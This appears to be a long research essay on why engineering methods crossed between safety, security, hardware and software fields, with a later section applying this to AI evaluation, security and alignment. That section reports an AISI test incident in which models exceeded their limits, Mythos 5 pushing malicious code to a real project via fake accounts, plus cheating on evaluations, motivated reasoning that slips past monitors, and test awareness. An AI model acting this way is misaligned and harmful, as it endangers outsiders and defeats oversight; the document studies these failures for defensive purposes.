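| Industrial control | IEC 61508 | IEC 62443 | IEC TR 63069 |
| Aviation | DO-178C, for software | DO-326A | DO-326A itself |

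The guidance is vague about the exchanges that a framework like Johnson's depends on. *On Computer-Aided Techniques for Supporting Safety and Security Co-Engineering* (2019) criticizes SAE J3061 and the European version of DO-326A because they recommend sharing information but don't specify what to share or how. It proposes software that automatically builds attack trees from fault trees and other safety documents, since an attacker may want to cause the same accident that a safety engineer wants to prevent.

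Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues report in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* that engineers in the car industry often assess safety and security risks separately and end up with requirements that interfere with each other. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Mastering cross divisional cybersecurity risk management in the automotive industry* describes companies in which one division rates security risks in a spreadsheet while others follow different standards, so nobody can compare the results. Vehicle engineers know in detail how a fault could injure road users, but they don't always pass this on to the people who run the car's online services.

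Putting safety and security engineers in one team does not necessarily solve the problem. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles*, many car companies already make the same engineers responsible for both, and these engineers tend to assume that a safe car must also be secure.

*Automatic Risk Management for Industrial* (Bhosale, 2026) finds that companies in industrial control still manage safety and security risks separately and largely by hand. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Tahara, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicts Between PSIRT and Safety Teams*. In January 2025 they questioned seven people at five large Japanese companies that make products such as industrial robots and control systems. One called safety and security "different religions". Safety analysis often began early in planning, while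 security staff tended to wait until the company had decided what the product should do. At one company, communications could not stop even for a moment, so the security staff were prepared to give up encryption and only check that nobody had altered the data.

Some interviewees said that the two teams rarely clashed. Tahara and colleagues attribute this to the teams assessing risks separately, so that they often didn't discover their conflicts, and to security staff finding it hard to argue once someone had raised a safety risk. The sample is small, and five of the seven interviewees worked in security while only one led a safety team, so safety engineers might describe the relationship differently.

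Most of them said their companies had almost nobody who understood both fields well enough to settle a dispute. Tahara and colleagues propose starting with a small joint group that reports directly to management, but have not shown that it works. One security manager doubted that attitudes would change without pressure from laws or standards. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is adding some of that pressure, though another company said it had no one who could interpret the law for both safety and security.

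## Why methods crossed in some cases and not in others

Intel made mathematical proof a routine part of chip design, while the makers of secure computers mostly gave it up. Failures could be very expensive in both businesses, so the cost of failure can't be the whole explanation. The table compares these two cases with the other four on seven factors that might have mattered.

| | Proof in chips | Proof in secure computers | Random test generation | Voting between programs | Hazard analysis and the Therac-25 | Safety and security |
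|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | Became routine for arithmetic, less so elsewhere | Stalled, with four top ratings in 76 evaluations | Three fields invented it; fuzzing later moved to chips with mixed results | Crossed quickly, then gave less than promised | Left software out until after the deaths | Diagrams crossed, but teams stayed apart |
| **Who paid for failures** | The manufacturer | The Pentagon | The manufacturer for chips, often the users for software | Passengers and operators | Patients | The public and customers |
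| **Precise specification?** | Yes, for arithmetic | Yes, with gaps | Yes for chips; fuzzing software needs none | Yes, but every version shared its flaws | Almost none | Separate ones that can conflict |
| **Workable method ready?** | Nearly | For designs, not for code | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Did people move or mix?** | Yes, from universities to Intel | Rarely, except on Blacker | Little at first | Unclear | No sign of it | Rarely |
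| **Effect of standards** | Defined the right answers | Demanded proof and restricted the tools | Spread the method among chip makers | Little | None forced AECL to track hazards | Kept the two processes separate |
| **Secrecy** | Low, since engineers published | High | Low for fuzzers, high for commercial simulators | Low | AECL reportedly denied knowing of earlier overdoses | High on the security side |
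| **Did the assumptions hold?** | Yes for correct results, no for leaks | Only in part | Mostly in software, less in chips | No | No | Not against attackers |

No single row of the table separates the cases where methods crossed from those where they didn't, but the row on who bore the losses comes closest. Intel and IBM lost money from bugs in their own chips and also decided how to look for them. The patients harmed by the Therac-25's faults had no say in how AECL tested it. The Pentagon falls in between, because the department as a whole lost the secrets, but the officials who bought its computers could save money by waiving the security requirement.

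Voting met few obstacles and crossed to software within a few years, so a method that transfers quickly does not necessarily succeed. The ease of transfer may even have done some harm, because engineers could build a voting system without first checking whether programs fail independently.

### Where separation made sense

Different costs justify much of the separation. A hazard analysis would be wasted on a payroll program. There were also technical reasons, and *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), describes one that favoured chips. A tool can produce an exact, finite model of a circuit directly from its design files. For a program, someone first has to define mathematically what every instruction in the programming language does, which is hard for languages such as C and Java. The model then usually needs simplifying before a computer can search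 it. It therefore made sense to start model checking with chips, regardless of what software engineers thought of the method.

Costs don't fully explain which methods people adopted, because people don't always adopt a method as soon as it pays. The programmers who spent an hour writing a fuzzer with Dan Luu kept using the technique, although bugs cost them no more than before. The Vancouver clinic, whose patients were at risk, evidently thought it worth the money to add its own interlock to the Therac-25, while the manufacturer, AECL, called the interlock redundant.

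### Habit, and what working together changed

Luu blamed habit, and the System Development Corporation's early trouble getting programmers and proof specialists to work together supports that view. But the company overcame the problem on the Blacker project, so differences in training did not have to prevent the two groups from collaborating.

The idea of a trading zone, from the history of physics, helps explain what changed. In *Trading Zone*, Galison asks how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders cooperate when they read different journals and sometimes disagree about what exists. His answer, taken from anthropology, is that two groups can trade without agreeing on what the goods mean. In one Colombian valley, peasants buy eggs from landowners' shops without trouble, though some of the peasants believe that a secretly baptised banknote will return to its owner and bring other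 notes with it. Galison calls the place where such exchanges happen a trading zone. It may be partly physical and partly a shared set of symbols.

The main example of methods crossing between fields is the wartime radar laboratory at MIT. An electrical engineer who had recorded sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer shared a corner of a room there with a physicist trained at Cambridge. One physicist argued that people had to work in the same group, because seminars seldom went into enough detail and written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". The theorist Julian Schwinger learned from the engineers to replace a complicated component with a simple imaginary circuit that behaved the same way from outside. He remained a physicist and later used a similar approach in quantum theory.

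Blacker had something like a trading zone, which the company's earlier project lacked. Each group learned enough of the other's notation and tools to exchange specifications and corrections while still doing its own job. The concept also gives some support to Johnson's proposal that safety and security teams keep their own methods and agree on what to exchange. It does little to explain the history of voting, because the method was easy to understand and the problem was the assumption behind it.

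### When professions defend their territory

The sociologist Andrew Abbott described professions as competing for jurisdiction, meaning control over a kind of work that clients, the state and others recognise as theirs. The National Security Agency's fight to keep a civilian agency from evaluating secure computers fits this description well.

The other cases show much less evidence of territorial fights. Intel wound down most of the testing of the Core i7's execution cluster, and the engineers who described the project reported no fight over it. The aviation committee argued at length about where security belonged in DO-326A, but its members may simply have disagreed about the engineering.

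Neither the safety analysts nor the testers of the Therac-25 took on the question of how its program could hurt a patient. Competition for jurisdiction is less useful for explaining this case than for explaining a fight over work that two groups want, because neither group noticed that the work needed doing.

Costs therefore explain more of the six cases than habit or territory do, provided we consider whether the people who chose the method also paid for the failures. Habit explains some of the delay in cases where a method was already worth using. Territory clearly mattered in one case, but there it delayed a whole line of research.

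### Model checking crossed twice

Model checking is an important group of methods that did cross between software and hardware. It began among people who studied the logic of programs, first succeeded in verifying chips, and then returned to software in a more powerful form.

Before model checking, researchers tried to verify programs by writing proofs by hand, which worked only for small programs. In the early 1980s, Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Sifakis and a colleague in France, independently proposed model checking, in which a computer searches all of a program's states. According to Emerson, the early reaction was mostly "confusion and disinterest". Logicians usually asked whether any possible system could satisfy a formula, and they were not interested in whether one particular system did. Many also doubted that model checking could work in practice.

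Emerson gives mostly practical reasons for model checking's later success. The method was automatic, and it could find bugs as well as prove their absence, which mattered because most programs are wrong. Designers could keep working while a separate team checked their work, and the company could still release the product at the deadline, however correct it was by then. Model checking therefore required designers to change very little, whereas the System Development Corporation's proofs, done partly by hand and partly with tools, needed much closer cooperation.

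Early model checkers could handle about a million states. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, realised that Randal Bryant's binary decision diagrams could represent whole sets of states, which let a checker handle each set at once. Later refinements took the number of states past 10^120. But the diagram for the middle bit of the product of two numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever order the variables come in.

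Researchers found a way round some of these limits by turning the search into a problem called satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT solver receives a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. Malik and Zhang (2009), in *Boolean Satisfiability*, explain why circuits suit this so well: their gates already perform the same three operations. Suppose the formulas f and g describe two signals in a chip. The signals always agree if no values can make this formula true:

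(f AND NOT g) OR (NOT f AND g)

To check behaviour over time, an engineer makes a copy of the system for each step. This is called bounded model checking. For two steps, the formula is

start(s₀) AND step(s₀, s₁) AND step(s₁, s₂) AND bad(s₂)

where s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the states before and after each step. For the chemical reactor, "bad" could mean catalyst in the vessel without enough cooling. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, they describe a way to reach the bad state in two steps. If it finds none, the engineer tries three steps, then four. This is an efficient way to find bugs, but it proves their absence only if the engineer can show that no longer sequence matters. In one example that Clarke and colleagues give, a circuit had 9,510 storage elements and its formula had about four million variables. The solver took 69 seconds to find a failure that needed 37 steps.

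### Carrying the solvers back to software

Bounded model checking needed much larger formulas for software than for hardware. In *CBMC*, Junges (2025) interviewed three of the people behind a tool that applies the method to C programs. An early version used a C program as the specification for a circuit, so the tool began as a link between the two fields. Daniel Kroening explains that a chip's adder is encoded once, whereas an addition inside a program's loop must be encoded again for every pass, so a loop that runs 1,000 times needs 1,000 copies of a 32-bit adder. Solving formulas of this size seemed hopeless until solvers improved in the early 2000s.

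Malik and Zhang show that SAT solving times fell by a factor of more than 500 between GRASP, a leading solver in 2000, and a solver from 2007. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) compares 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and finds that better algorithms contributed more to the improvement than better hardware.

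Chip verification helped produce these better algorithms. Bounded model checking gave solver developers difficult problems with tens of thousands of variables, and the new solvers handled them up to 100 times faster than any other approach. Software engineers then benefited from these solvers. Amazon Web Services now runs CBMC automatically when programmers change certain code, to prove properties such as the absence of memory errors up to a chosen number of loop passes.

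Another technique also moved from hardware to software. Robert Kurshan had developed a way to check a circuit by starting with a simplified model of it. Clarke's group generalised the method. In their version, if the simplified model fails, a tool tests whether the real system can fail in the same way. If it can't, the tool adds detail to the model and tries again. Microsoft's SLAM project used this approach to check software.

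Hardware and software researchers also mixed. A photograph in the anniversary volume edited by Grumberg and Veith (2008) shows Bryant and Kurshan, who had worked on circuits, with Gerard Holzmann, who developed the SPIN model checker. SPIN uses a technique that suits software with several processes running at once, because it avoids checking every ordering of events when different orderings lead to the same result.

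### A file format that asked for no agreement

Solvers spread partly because users did not have to understand them. In 1993 a solver competition introduced a plain text format for SAT problems, which is still in use. For example, the formula

(x₁ OR NOT x₂) AND (x₂ OR x₃)

becomes two lines, "1 −2 0" and "2 3 0", after a header that gives the number of variables and clauses. A minus sign means NOT, and 0 ends the line. A chip engineer can give such a file to any solver without knowing how the solver works, and the solver's author doesn't need to know that the variables are wires.

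Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, use the term "boundary objects" for things that different groups can adapt to their own purposes but that remain recognisably the same for everyone. One example is the standard form that collectors filled in for a zoology museum in Berkeley. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment limits where species live, but he depended on amateur collectors and trappers, many of whom had little interest in the theory. The forms came with instructions for recording where and when they caught each animal, so they could contribute without learning the theory. Star and Griesemer write that the methods specified "how, and not what or why".

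The solver format worked this way, as did the requirements that Airbus wrote to allow either tests or proofs. The guidance on connecting car safety and security did not, because it recommended sharing information without specifying what to share. A familiar appearance isn't enough either, since fault trees and attack trees look alike but their OR gates need different arithmetic. *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !*, a later article on boundary objects, similarly criticizes researchers who focus on an object's flexibility and neglect how each group's work gives it a more exact use.

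The fields shared verification methods much more successfully than validation methods. Hardware and software engineers could share a file format for solvers, but while a solver can work on any property that someone writes down, it can't determine which properties matter. Sifakis notes that software can automatically check whether a set of requirements is consistent, whereas specialists have not even agreed on what it means for requirements to be complete. Hazard analysis deals mainly with completeness, so system safety engineers could not build their most important skill into a tool as easily.

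### The limits of the comparison

Six cases cannot show which factor decided the outcome. Even if every point in the table had a yes or no answer, seven points would allow 2^7, or 128, combinations. The cases cover at most six of these, so a writer could make almost any factor look decisive.

Hindsight also affected the choice of cases. They all left enough documents to reconstruct them, whereas a method that nobody thought of borrowing leaves very few. Successes that caused little conflict may be missing too. For example, chip designers adopted code coverage from software, which a historian looking for conflict could easily overlook. Many of the sources are also participants with a method or a decision to defend.

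Some entries in the table rely on hindsight. We can call proof "nearly" ready for Intel in 1994 because we know Intel was using it in production by 1999. An engineer in 1994 might reasonably have expected it to take fifteen years, or to fail as it had in secure computing.

### Five predictions

The following predictions are based on these cases, so testing them requires other evidence, which could come from later accidents, new standards and younger fields, such as those concerned with AI.

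1. An accident spreads a method only if a workable one is ready. "Workable" has to mean something that people could judge before the accident, such as previous use on a real product. Proof met that condition before the Pentium bug, because INMOS had used it on microcode in the 1980s. After Spectre, Intel's engineers found potential leaks within weeks because their tools and specifications already existed. The Therac-25 accidents prompted new rules on reporting and testing, but engineers had no well-established way to include software in a hazard analysis, and it spread slowly. If a field made a previously untried method routine within about three years of an accident, that would count against the prediction. An accident that changed nothing despite a ready method would not, since the prediction doesn't say that readiness is enough.

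2. Methods travel with people more than with papers. NASA took over the Air Force's system safety programme along with many of its engineers and contractors, and Intel brought in Carl-Johan Seger, who had helped develop the technique it went on to use. Luu's hour-long sessions also worked where an essay had not. Solvers and QuickCheck are partial exceptions because people could use or copy the software, so the prediction applies mainly to methods that need judgement, such as hazard analysis or writing specifications. Suppose some teams only read about such a method while others gained an experienced member. If the first group used it as often and as well, the prediction would be wrong.

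3. Certification that names tools freezes them. Once the NSA had endorsed particular proof tools, they improved little. The aviation supplement DO-333 instead sets out what a proof has to establish, and the solver competitions fixed a file format but left everyone free to write a better solver. The evidence for harm comes from a single case, in which export controls and a tiny market also held the tools back. An official list of approved tools that improved as fast as their unlisted rivals over five years would be good evidence against the prediction.

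4. Secrecy slows transfer. Cold War secrecy kept system safety obscure outside the military, and researchers who wanted to speed up hardware fuzzing could not alter commercial simulators. Malik and Zhang could not even tell how one promising method for solving SAT problems, Stålmarck's algorithm, compared with the others, because the efficient versions were proprietary. Secrecy can still be right, as with instructions for destroying a generator, but it has this cost. The prediction would fail if secret methods regularly reached other organizations as quickly as published ones of similar usefulness and price.

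5. Borrowed methods fail where an unstated assumption does not hold. Here, failing means giving much less than users expected, as voting did because programs do not fail independently. Similarly, software fuzzers rely on serious faults causing crashes, and fault-tree arithmetic assumes that nobody is choosing the easiest branch. To test the prediction, someone would have to write down a method's assumptions before borrowing it and then measure whether they hold in the new field. If an important one turned out to be false and the method still delivered the calculated benefit, the prediction would be wrong.

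## How separate AI evaluation, AI security and alignment research are

Some of these predictions can be checked against three younger fields that are still developing. AI evaluators measure what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. AI security specialists protect AI systems from attackers and limit the use of AI in attacks. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does all three kinds of work.

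| Field | Main question | One of AISI's projects in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation | What can the model do? | Comparing the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with that of leading American models |
| AI security | Can an attacker break or misuse it? | Automatically finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's defences |
| Alignment research | Will it act as intended when it could do otherwise? | Testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research |

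AI evaluation and alignment research overlap in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes these from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do.

### Venues and vocabulary

AI security has the easiest literature to find. Its researchers can publish at long-established computer security conferences and, since 2023, at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Alignment research is more scattered. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, and the latest work often appeared in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. To collect it, they had to search the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Evaluators at AISI publish many of their results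 as reports on the institute's own site. A security specialist who reads only conference proceedings will miss much of what the other two fields produce.

The fields also sometimes use the same words to mean different things. In security, a red team plays the part of an attacker. AISI's Red Team does this when it looks for jailbreaks, but it also runs alignment tests to see what a model will do when nobody is attacking it. When the institute tests AI companies' monitoring systems, the attacker is an AI model trying to avoid detection. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats red teaming and safety evaluation together as one branch of alignment research, a grouping many security specialists would not expect.

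"Robustness" can mean that a model resists attackers or that it copes with situations unlike those in its training. These properties differ because unfamiliar situations arise by chance, while an attacker searches for one that makes the model fail. Fault trees and attack trees need different arithmetic for the same reason.

"Safety" has the least fixed meaning of these words. Navaie uses it for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, with alignment as one part. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute in 2024 and later replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". An evaluator might call a model safe because it can't carry out a cyberattack, a security specialist because its filters block requests for one, and an alignment researcher because it wouldn't attack anyone even without the filters. A model could easily be safe in only one of these senses.

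Navaie uses "independent verification" to mean that someone else has replicated, audited or attacked a result, whereas in the older fields "verification" means checking a system against its specification. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, so the researchers seem to have been willing to admit doubts. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing independent verification could be as high as about 28 per cent, and Navaie coded all the papers alone.

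### What the co-authorship data measure

The largest study of who works with whom in this area is about a different division. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with matters such as bias, fairness and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them as follows:

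1. They drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, and kept papers that matched at least one.
2. A language model read each title and abstract and removed papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442.
3. Each paper received a score, the number of safety keywords it matched divided by all the keywords it matched. A paper that matched "red teaming", "jailbreaking" and "hate speech" would score 2/3.
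4. A score of 1 made a paper purely safety, a score of 0 made it purely ethics, and anything in between made it mixed. Authors received labels in the same way, from all their papers together.

The second step was necessary because, in a trial, keyword matching alone had misclassified 41 per cent of unrelated papers as safety and 56 per cent as ethics. The final collection had 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

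Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 per cent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but the three fit together. If 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations stay inside safety, there are 73.5/26.5, or 2.77, of these for every one that crosses to ethics. The same calculation for ethics gives 2.14. The overall share is therefore

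(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1 per cent

This sum has no separate category for mixed authors, although they made up 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network. It must still have counted them, because every collaboration across the divide involves at least one. Any paper that a safety author and an ethics author write together gives at least one of them a mixed record. The calculation presumably assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp. So "over 80 per cent inside one camp" does not mean that over 80 per cent of collaborations were between people who worked only on safety or only on ethics.

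The method also makes some separation inevitable. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their labels, which makes them more likely to be put in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but that doesn't correct for this effect. There probably is a real gap between the camps, since ethics has two conferences of its own, which supplied about a fifth of the papers, but the 83.1 per cent figure is likely to exaggerate it.

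Roytburg and Miller's other well-known finding is that a few people connect safety and ethics. In the abstract, including the version published in July 2026, 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections, but the figure in the results section is for authors. The 5 per cent with the most co-authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, compared with 86.4 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Well-connected people therefore link almost any two groups in this network, and the boundary between safety and ethics adds very little to the figure. Paths of at most five co-author links connected 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs but only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics.

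None of this measures how separate evaluation, security and alignment are from each other. The safety keywords include "dangerous capabilities evaluation", "prompt injection" and "AI alignment research", so all three fields count as safety. One heading covers both jailbreaking, a security problem, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The language model was also told to reject papers about protection from traditional cybersecurity threats, which removed some of the people AI security specialists would be most likely to work with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise compared safety with ethics, and counted papers from AISI, alignment laboratories and evaluation groups together. They warn that communities that coexist without engaging with each other may "rediscover" ideas, as happened with random test generation, but they don't count how often this happens.

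A smaller co-authorship network shows a more connected field. Two social science doctoral students built it from 200 prominent AI safety papers by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95 per cent of the authors belonged to a single connected group. Universities, companies and non-profit organizations worked together almost as often as they would have if they had chosen partners without regard to type of institution, although the largest AI companies worked less with other institutions. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 per cent of the quarter who did most to connect the others. The students compared the field to a trading zone.

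The network's compilers chose the papers by hand, largely from reading lists and the work of prominent researchers, and were still asking for corrections. This method favours well-connected people. One critic pointed out that a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection. The network also groups authors by employer rather than by field, so it doesn't distinguish a security specialist from an alignment researcher at the same company. A direct measurement would need papers from computer security conferences and separate labels for evaluation, security and alignment, preferably assigned by people from each field.

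### The July 2026 cyber test

An accident at AISI provides more direct evidence of how the three fields work together. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven AI models, which had to find a protected piece of data on simulated networks. To test the limits of the models' abilities, AISI gave them internet access and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. Both choices were common in evaluations of this kind.

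In 10 of the runs, a model took action against real people or organizations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

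AISI's security team found the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They searched the records of all 122 runs with automated tools and by hand. The remedies, which also came from security practice, were tighter control of network access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its limits.

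AISI already had much of this knowledge. It used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. On 21 July its Red Team had reported finding models that cheated in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. That report gave the evaluators a reason to doubt that models would stay within the rules, although it did not predict the accident, because cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger. On 23 July another post described how AISI staff were testing leading AI companies' monitors, while the institute's own cyber exercise had no monitor built for it.

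AISI had relied on the models' alignment training and had not instructed them not to target outsiders, because it did not think this was clearly necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to infer that no permitted solution existed. This mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, since models also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

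On 23 October, AISI published a second investigation and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by its alignment team. AISI (2026) treated why the model had misbehaved as a separate question from the security work, because a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and changed it:

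1. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated.
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system invented the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

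After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, because correcting the model's answers didn't stop it from attacking. Five other models showed the same inconsistency, but for three of them it shrank or disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

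Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also contain. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had used the same term in August for separate incidents involving Anthropic's models, which it blamed on both alignment and poor operational security. According to Anthropic, the models had been told in those tests that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

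Motivated reasoning also matters to security specialists, because some of their monitors work by reading a model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model had reasoned its way to treating the action as legitimate. A security team that leaves alignment to others can therefore end up with a monitor that misses actions the model has rationalized.

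The accident also led to a new kind of evaluation, in which Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent |
| Opus 5 | 1 per cent |
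| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent |

AISI had already used this approach on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model, as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes. Simulation solved the security problem but made the results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected an alignment test far more often, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

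### Accidents

The aftermath fits the prediction that a method spreads after an accident only if a workable one already exists. AISI could extend its existing network controls to cyber tests. Two months after the accident, it had results for an unreleased model from a simulated version of the exercise. It ran the simulations with its own version of Petri, an alignment-testing tool that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had published in October 2025. Nobody had a ready method for testing a model that recognises tests or for removing motivated reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues still describe as a subject for future research.

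This is fairly weak support, because only four months of the three-year test period for the prediction have passed, and the changes are mostly AISI's own. The Record reported in August that similar announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic had already unsettled policymakers, and Meta and Google have since disclosed incidents too. If evaluators elsewhere adopt the same controls over the next year or two, that will be better evidence that accidents cause methods to spread between organizations.

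### People

AISI's use of Petri fits the prediction that methods spread more through people than through papers. Kai Fronsdal, Petri's first-named developer, is also one of five authors on AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra. This means that someone who had helped to build an alignment tool also worked on a cyber evaluation that used it, much as Carl-Johan Seger brought symbolic simulation to Intel. But Petri is open source, so AISI might have managed without Fronsdal. A better test would compare teams that only downloaded Petri with teams that worked with one of its developers.

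Like the cases of Boeing and Intel in the older fields, the accident suggests that people with the same employer don't necessarily share methods. AISI had experts on containment, monitoring and misbehaving models, but its cyber evaluators still ran their exercise with open internet access and without a dedicated monitor. The institute says it had once judged that risk acceptable and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The prediction should therefore be narrowed to say that methods spread when people work on the same project, not merely for the same employer.

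### Secrecy

AISI and Anthropic limited secrecy during their joint work by letting a few researchers at each read the complete records of the accident and a larger group read versions without the sensitive details. They also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to review the case. But AISI did not have detailed information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task. They had only indirect evidence for this, and recommended that people with access to the training process investigate it.

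If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, other developers may be training the same fault into their own models, but because of this gap they can't learn from the investigation which part of the training to change. For safety research in general, Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure as a compromise that takes into account both dangerous information and commercial confidentiality.

The investigation is consistent with the prediction that secrecy slows the transfer of methods, but one case isn't enough to measure by how much. That would require comparing published methods with secret ones. AISI's list of 15 bad arguments could be part of that comparison. The list is public and explains what is wrong with each argument, so any company can search its own models' reasoning for them. If the list spreads no faster than equally useful secret methods, that would be evidence against the prediction.

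## Hazard analysis, safety cases and certification in AI

After the July accident, AISI relied mainly on controls from computer security. People who work on AI safety have also borrowed hazard analysis, safety cases and independent certification from the industries that build aircraft, reactors and oil platforms. Those industries mostly make products that change slowly and can't tell a test from real use, whereas leading AI models change every few months and some appear to recognise tests.

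### Safety as a property of the whole system

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts, calls safety and reliability engineering "particularly relevant" to general-purpose AI, but adds that researchers still have to work out how to extend the field's methods to such systems. In a reply, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) argues that the report confuses safety with the reliability of the model by defining a safe system as one that avoids harmful outputs.

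Dobbe applies Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI. A face recognition system that never makes a mistake could help someone persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. In both cases, the model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether people will get hurt.

Dobbe also uses Leveson's phrase "the curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can design, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do. Large AI models are an extreme case, since even their developers can't fully explain how they work. A general-purpose model also has no particular setting in which its safety can be judged. Dobbe therefore calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests simpler, specialised systems for many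 safety-critical uses.

This is a good argument against calling a model safe in isolation, but it understates how much the model matters. The same programming error killed patients in the Therac-25 and blew fuses in the Therac-20. But in AISI's simulated hacking exercises, some models attacked outsiders far more often than others in the same setting, even if the models' awareness of being tested explains part of the difference. A developer can probably make a system safer by improving the model as well as by changing what surrounds it.

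*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) studies past disasters and reaches conclusions similar to Dobbe's. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy, and the title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety.) It describes organizations that underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always rushed, hide bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame.

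One of their examples is a health care model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but didn't notice that their choice of measure had introduced it. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, much as testing the chemical reactor's program against its specification would have missed the danger there.

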